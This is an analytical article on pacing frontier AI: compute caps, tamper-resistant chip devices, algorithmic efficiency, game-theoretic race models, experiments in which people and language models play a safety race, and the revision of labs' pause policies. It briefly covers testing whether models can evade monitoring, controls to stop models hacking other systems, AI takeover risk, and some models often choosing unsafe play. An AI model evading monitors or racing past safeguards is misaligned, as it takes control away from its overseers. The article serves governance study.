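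Unlike the methods above, this one has worked in experiments, though only on small models such as GPT-2. The memorisation effect was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. But Choi and colleagues do not claim that the tests would catch every form of cheating. The checker also has to see the training data and the weights, which few companies would show to a rival's government.

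The method can miss small changes to the data. This is a serious problem for a rule against training on instructions for making pathogens, because a small number of documents might be enough to teach a model something dangerous. It hardly matters for a cap on FLOP, since a few extra documents add almost nothing to the total. A valid proof also covers only the run the developer declared, so inspectors would still need chip logs or some other way to rule out a secret one.

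### Devices that enforce the rule

The methods described so far detect a violation, sometimes weeks after the run has ended. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that could prevent one. ARIA commissioned the work, and Dalrymple and Ammann are among its co-authors. A flexHEG puts an AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor, and all data to and from the chip pass through that processor.

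The second processor can record what the chip does and sign statements about it. Devices in a cluster can combine their statements into a single claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total. The devices could also enforce rules. A cluster might pause a large run until the developer has tested the model, or halt it when the model's score passes a limit. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip. Each device could require a software update every few months and stop working without one, so that old rules would not stay in force by accident.

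The cost would include new hardware for every chip and a supply chain that all parties can inspect, but Petrie and colleagues' overview does not give a total. The device would have to withstand attacks by governments that have unlimited time with it. Whoever can change the rules would have power over other people's computers, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could share this control.

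The second processor is also hard to trust, because its manufacturer could build in a hidden flaw that no inspection would find. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network device to avoid this problem. Each side has its own processors and monitors the other's through passive splitters in the optical cables, so neither has to trust a chip the other might have altered.

Some parts of the device already exist. Nvidia sells chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. As of April 2025, this did not yet work across several chips at once. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the full device is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simple rules.

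### How a fixed cap loosens

Even perfect measurement of FLOP would be of limited use if FLOP stopped tracking danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than a third of the FLOP used by the 90-day run in the earlier example. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress (better training methods) has been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

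Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. After t years, a run at a fixed cap C would then achieve what a run of C × 6^t achieves today. To stay equally strict, the cap would have to fall to C/6^t. The table starts from a cap of 10^26 FLOP and assumes chips get no faster. Its last column uses Shavit's formula with the same assumptions as before.

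| Years from now | What a run of 10^26 FLOP is worth in today's FLOP | Cap that would be as strict as 10^26 today | H100s needed to reach that cap in 90 days | Chips to inspect each month, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 37 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 225 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 1,360 |

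Inspecting known chips would remain feasible, since even after three years inspectors would examine only about 1.4 percent of them each month. Finding hidden sites would become infeasible. After one year, a forbidden run would need only about half the chips a site must hold for satellites to spot it reliably, and after three years the chips would fit in two containers. The cap would also begin to affect many more people, since by the third year it would be close to the size of the training run for GPT-3, a model from 2020.

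These figures probably exaggerate what a small secret project could do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A secret project would also need to know the latest methods.

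The cap also loosens faster because chips keep improving and because models can gain ability after training by reasoning at length before they answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early on that such reasoning would weaken rules about the scale of pretraining. The sixfold figure may itself be out of date. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports METR's estimate that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the four years before, although measured capabilities have not sped up to match.

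LessWrong users disagreed about how bad Kaplan's news was. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. That reading is fair, but it is reassuring only until the same capabilities require less compute.

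Some laws give developers extra duties when a training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this threshold alone can miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, and expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about 15 months of progress. Regulators can keep lowering a threshold that only decides which developers to inspect, because inspection does little harm to a developer with a harmless model. It would be much harder for them to keep lowering a threshold above which training is banned.

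### What to limit instead

One alternative is to limit capability directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is easy to measure during a run, and it falls with better algorithms as well as with more chips.

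Kaplan replied that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would lead developers to train smaller models with more, and possibly less safe, reinforcement learning.

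Kaplan would combine an index of the finished model's capabilities with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index takes reinforcement learning into account but is not very precise. On the public index from Epoch AI, a research group, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, each with an uncertainty of about ±3 points. A limit of 162 would have allowed GPT-5.5 Pro and banned Claude Fable 5, though the scores are too uncertain to tell which is more capable. Developers also have to train a model before anyone can score it, so the score comes too late to prevent the training.

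A cap on single runs does nothing about the many smaller experiments that produce better algorithms, so another approach is to limit the computing used for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by the AI Futures Project, want each company to disclose regularly how it divides its computing between customers, safeguards, safety work and research that makes models more capable. An independent auditor would check the figures, and the company would hold capability research to 15 percent of the total, down from 64 percent in their illustration. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent a takeover by AI unless governments use the time to set up something more durable.

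The cap is a share of a growing total, so a company that doubles its chips also doubles its permitted research. The cap also requires a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the most robust definition would include everything an AI company does. They offer a narrower one that allows for safety work and serving customers, and they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

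Companies would have good reason to relabel their jobs or do the research on rented computers. Dean and Larsen concede in the longer version on their website (2026) that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reports using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows.

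The most direct limits would apply to AI systems that do AI research. A rule might require a company to wait a set number of days before a new model helps build the next one, or prohibit some kinds of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could read the code and data from every large run to look for forbidden methods. But many experiments need few chips, so a company could move them to a small site that inspectors have not found.

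Companies have begun to publish measurements of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing. Anthropic plans to have outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, check such figures while working inside the company with access like an employee's.

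The public may learn little from these checks, as an early attempt shows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

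## Why competition leaves safety undersupplied: models and experiments

Proofs, safety cases and inspections all take a developer's money or time, and some expose its secrets. A company without rivals might accept this burden to protect its future profits. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to explain why companies in a race accept less of it. The models are very simplified, but this makes it easy to see which assumption leads to which result.

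### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

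Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the benefit equals the cost:

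se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ/(en) is greater than 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with e = 1 and μ = 2.

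| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind lowers its safety until the rival would no longer gain by undercutting it. Halving the enmity reduces the 42 percent in the table to 23 percent. Both patterns have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

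These teams choose once and cannot react to each other. They can therefore use information to work out how much safety they have to give up to win, but not to check whether a rival is keeping a promise.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They also find that adding companies increases both speed and risk. Above a critical number of companies, each one races even though the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence is negative. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few companies it can also make the outcome safer,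 because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that can watch each other and change course at any time. Each advances its capability at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety level, representing the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither company's capability exceeds that level. Once either company's does, both face the same hazard, which may grow as the gap between capability and the safety level widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

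A company's own progress makes its profits grow at rate a, and its rival's progress reduces them at rate b, which is smaller than a. If both companies advance at speed v, each company's profits grow at rate v(a − b). Both companies discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the companies are level with each other and with the safety level. If they pace, they both advance at speed g and never face any hazard. For every unit of profit they earn at the start, pacing forever is worth

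P = 1/(r − g(a − b)).

If they race, they advance at speed 1 and move further and further above the safety level. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the resulting danger as an effective hazard h, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

R = 1/(r + h − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(a − b) is no larger than r + h − (a − b), which simplifies to

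h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The left-hand side is the danger the companies avoid by slowing from speed 1 to speed g, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a = 2, b = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and h = 0.9. The cutoff is then 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both companies would be 16 percent better off if they paced.

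The companies may race anyway. A company that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)a, rather than the (1 − g)(a − b) it would give up if both slowed down, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. It also avoids danger only while it is ahead, since the hazard depends on the more capable company. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if h is above (1 − g)a, which is 1 in this example. At h = 0.9, a company with a small lead gets 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing immediately.

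The two cutoffs create three regions. The table keeps the other numbers the same and varies the effective hazard.

| Effective hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (below both cutoffs) | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 (between the cutoffs) | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 (above both cutoffs) | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, each company can keep the other slow by threatening to race if the other speeds up. But if each expects the other to race, both will race and end up worse off.

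In the lowest region the companies race forever, and disaster is certain eventually because the hazard never goes away. They accept this because they heavily discount distant profits. The cutoffs depend only on profits and the speed of safety research, so a danger too small to slow the companies could still be far larger than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted the harm to society.

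Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because the companies then give up less growth by pacing. A lower discount rate also favours pacing. But if capability starts far above the safety level, the leading company races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime.

### Hidden progress

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their best AI models. In another version of the model, a company's capability becomes visible to rivals and starts to affect profits and risk only after a delay L. A company that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react, and this lead keeps raising its profits after the rival starts to race.

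With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

With no delay, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as open racing. At a delay of about 0.61 units of time, it is worth 0.40, the same as pacing, and at longer delays it is worth more. Above the upper cutoff, companies can sustain pacing whatever the delay, and below the lower cutoff they cannot sustain it at all. Between the cutoffs, a company can benefit from revealing its internal progress early, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it.

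This version assumes that hidden models are harmless until they are released, but the break-ins of 2026 involved models under internal testing. A company that raced in secret could therefore endanger its rivals long before they could respond.

Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop only once, permanently, and that learn of the other's stop after a random delay. If detection is slow, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. The companies may also suspect each other of being a reckless type that never stops. When trust is low, they always race until disaster, and when it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster detection can then backfire at first, because a company that will quickly learn of its rival's stop may prefer to wait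 for the rival to go first. If detection becomes faster still, stopping immediately is stable again.

### The prize and the hazard externality

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates two reasons companies race. One is commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is the hazard externality, the danger a company creates for others and therefore ignores. In the model, a catastrophe destroys every company's business, but each company counts only the loss of its own.

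Three companies choose what share of their computing to spend on making models more capable. The takeoff period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety research more time to reduce the accumulated hazard H.

Suppose one of the three companies considers delaying by a month. Waiting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and its lower odds of winning reduce it by another 2.5 percent. Because the other two carry on, it removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would reduce H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. Under a common rule nobody's odds of winning change, so another month is worthwhile for the companies if it reduces H by at least 0.0025, which is 1/33 of the reduction a racing company requires.

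| Scenario | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
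| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures depend on scenario assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing on capability research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and only the comparison with a common rule is a result. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, and the racing company's requirement is only 7 times higher. If that probability is below about 12 percent, companies don't choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest. The model also ignores revenue from customers during the takeoff, which could change how fast companies want to go.

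The common rule is not the best one for society either, because it maximises the companies' combined payoff and leaves out the losses everyone else would suffer in a catastrophe. A rule that included those losses would probably be stricter.

One company's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. The restrained company gives up most of its chance at the prize but still faces the risk its rivals create. A joint promise to slow down would not hold by itself, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

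The models differ on how rivals respond when one company becomes more cautious. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, as UChicago News describes it, a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small increase in caution by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A company deciding whether to slow down first would need to know which case it was in, and nobody has measured this.

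Requiring more safety research also has only a modest effect if speed is not limited. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing, racing companies increase their capability research to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 percent. The race would also slow if every company published its findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. But real companies publish late and selectively, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the findings.

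### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played an online race in pairs. Each player took the role of a company and repeatedly chose between Safe development, which advanced it one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced it 1.5 steps. Each player also earned the following payoff in every round.

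| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival chose Safe | Payoff if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

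With a maximum of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe for nine rounds earn 59 each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect only about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe breaks the tie at a 10 percent risk and can expect about 99. With a maximum of 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

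The researchers predicted, before collecting data, that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either.

The findings about rivalry came from exploratory analysis afterwards. In a level race, players who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After both players had chosen Safe, being further ahead made Unsafe less likely, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was to make Unsafe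 slightly more likely.

Every player had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made people less safe. Each player also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment did not test the hazard externality. It does suggest that people match the risks their rivals take, which could make an early unsafe choice spread.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race and collected 60 records of play from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People also varied much more than copies of any one model did.

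In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently increase unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When its instructions described an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent).

Some models may not understand the game well enough for their choices to show how cautious they are. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When they gave it the arithmetic for each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent. A low rate of Unsafe choices in this game is therefore weak evidence that a model would act cautiously if it helped to run a real company.

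### Safety that customers cannot see

Customers could weaken the incentive to race by paying more for models from safer developers. But when catastrophes are rare, customers cannot tell which developers are safer. Suppose a customer thinks a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The customer would need to see about 300 years without a catastrophe to become 95 percent sure of the lower figure.

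Investors have the same difficulty. They can see that a cautious developer releases its models later and spends more on testing, but not the disaster it may have prevented. A careless developer looks more efficient until something goes wrong. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will not pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer one.

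Better information would solve only part of the problem. A catastrophe would harm customers whichever developer they had paid, and one customer's purchase hardly changes how the industry behaves. Even a well-informed customer might therefore buy the cheaper or more capable model and hope that others would pay for safety. Shareholders have more influence over a developer, but they can lose no more than they invested, however large the damage to others.

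Developers do have a commercial reason to prevent failures that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes files or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. These failures are common enough for customers to compare products by how often they occur. Some of the work that prevents them may also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but a developer can make a reliable product while neglecting to secure its model weights or monitor its internal agents.

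### Changing the assumptions

It may seem that companies would stop racing if a disaster also ruined the winner. All the models above already assume that it would, and companies often race anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, works out when the winner's own losses are enough to change the game. Suppose winning is worth W, a disaster costs D, and whoever builds the AI causes a disaster with probability q. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so it is better to hold back too when

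q > W/(W + D).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, q only has to exceed 10 percent. Both sides can then hold back without any penalties, provided each is sure that the other will. Racing is still stable too, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The result depends heavily on whose losses count. Suppose a company cares only about its own business, which is worth 1 today, and winning would add 10. It holds back only if the chance of disaster is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. A commenter on the post adds that a decision-maker who expects advanced AI to cure ageing could place an enormous value on winning, which would also raise the threshold.

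Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that the risk of disaster gives a company no reason to hold back if a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous AI, because the company's expected loss from disaster is the same whether it leads or follows. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI is safe with probability 0.9, and the winner takes everything. Leading beats following once the AI is worth more than 1.1, however bad a disaster would be. If the loss from a disaster is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the AI is worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss is 1,000, the region extends to 112.

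The cost of disaster cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway, and equally dangerously. It no longer does if one company's restraint leads the other to wait, or gives it time to make its AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Tan's argument therefore applies best to the last moments of a race, when it is too late to influence the rival.

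Companies can also misjudge the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345 when the effective hazard is 0.9. A company that wrongly believes the hazard is 0.4 will value racing at 0.417, so it races. One such company is enough to start a race, so adding companies makes a race more likely even if none of them is especially careless. If each company has an independent 30 percent chance of underestimating the danger this badly, the chance that at least one does is 66 percent with three companies and 83 percent with five.

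Overconfidence in one's own safety has a similar effect, which grows with the loss a disaster would cause. Suppose a company in Tan's model believes its own AI is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 percent, and a disaster would cause a loss of 100. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss by 10. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the company would go first even if the AI had no commercial value. Both companies can believe their own AI is the safer one, though at most one can be right.

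Sales could push in the other direction if customers rewarded safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model makes profits depend only on capability, but it is easy to extend. Suppose that customers' distrust reduces the growth of profits by c whenever the companies race above the safety level. Pacing is then worth at least as much as racing when

h + c ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

Losing customers has the same effect on this comparison as an equal increase in the hazard. In the example with a hazard of 0.4 and a cutoff of 0.5, a loss of c = 0.1 would make pacing as valuable as racing. The companies would lose these sales only if customers could see the danger, so if they raced with hidden internal models, they would lose none until someone found out.

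## What developers have promised, and what happened under pressure

In the economic models, a company has little reason to slow down alone, but the leading developers began by promising to stop if necessary, even if others did not. Since 2023 they have published policies on when they would halt work on a dangerous model, and they have revised those policies as the race has sped up.

### How the promises to pause changed

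METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve policies published by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

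| Developer | First policy on pausing | Later version | If rivals do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: no training or release without adequate safeguards | Version 3.4, July 2026: promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | No promise to delay if close rivals have weak safeguards |
| OpenAI | December 2023: further development only if the risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | Version 2, April 2025: a model with "Critical" capabilities needs safeguards during development | May lower its safeguards, under certain conditions |
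| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or take other measures, if safeguards are not ready | Version 3.0, September 2025: still has conditions for halting development | February 2025 version: following the policy may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

Google DeepMind's first policy let it respond by pausing or by taking other measures, such as more precise tests, so it never promised to pause in every case. OpenAI's first policy required it to stop development above a cutoff. Its second policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

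OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than nothing, but if every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all, because the others would only have to do slightly better.

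Anthropic's original promise was the clearest, and it has changed the most. In October 2024, the company still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The revision that month lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant dangers came mainly from other routes.

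The major change came with version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Some stricter measures, including security meant to withstand well-resourced attackers, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

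Anthropic's reason is close to the economists' argument. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

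The argument is sound but incomplete. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. That is still some benefit, and Anthropic gave up its promise before keeping it had required a damaging pause. The company conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic had always been able to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Any promise in the policy is a weak guarantee because the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz also asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

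### What Anthropic still promises

The current policy contains two promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The delay can therefore last only about as long as the lead. Dario Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay may last a few months at most.

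The second promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make such an argument too. Anthropic will then match its competitors' safety, delaying if necessary. This is close to the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the condition is difficult to meet because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting that evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four would be only 41 percent.

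Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some have weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. It may also continue, arguing that its own models add little to a risk others are already creating. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve, and the company must publish an analysis of how its competitors compare. These procedural checks are useful, but they don't limit the risk.

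In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the second threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. That autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR's measure is narrower than the policy's, but its estimate suggests that these promises could soon matter.

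### The calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Seeking outside help makes sense if no single company can slow down much by itself.

Amodei made his own call in September. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, he cited a sharp acceleration in AI progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

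His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depended on other people. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably. A company risks very little by endorsing a joint slowdown, because it does not have to slow down until the others agree.

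The most formal joint statement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on September 29. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

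1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to prevent it from hacking other systems.
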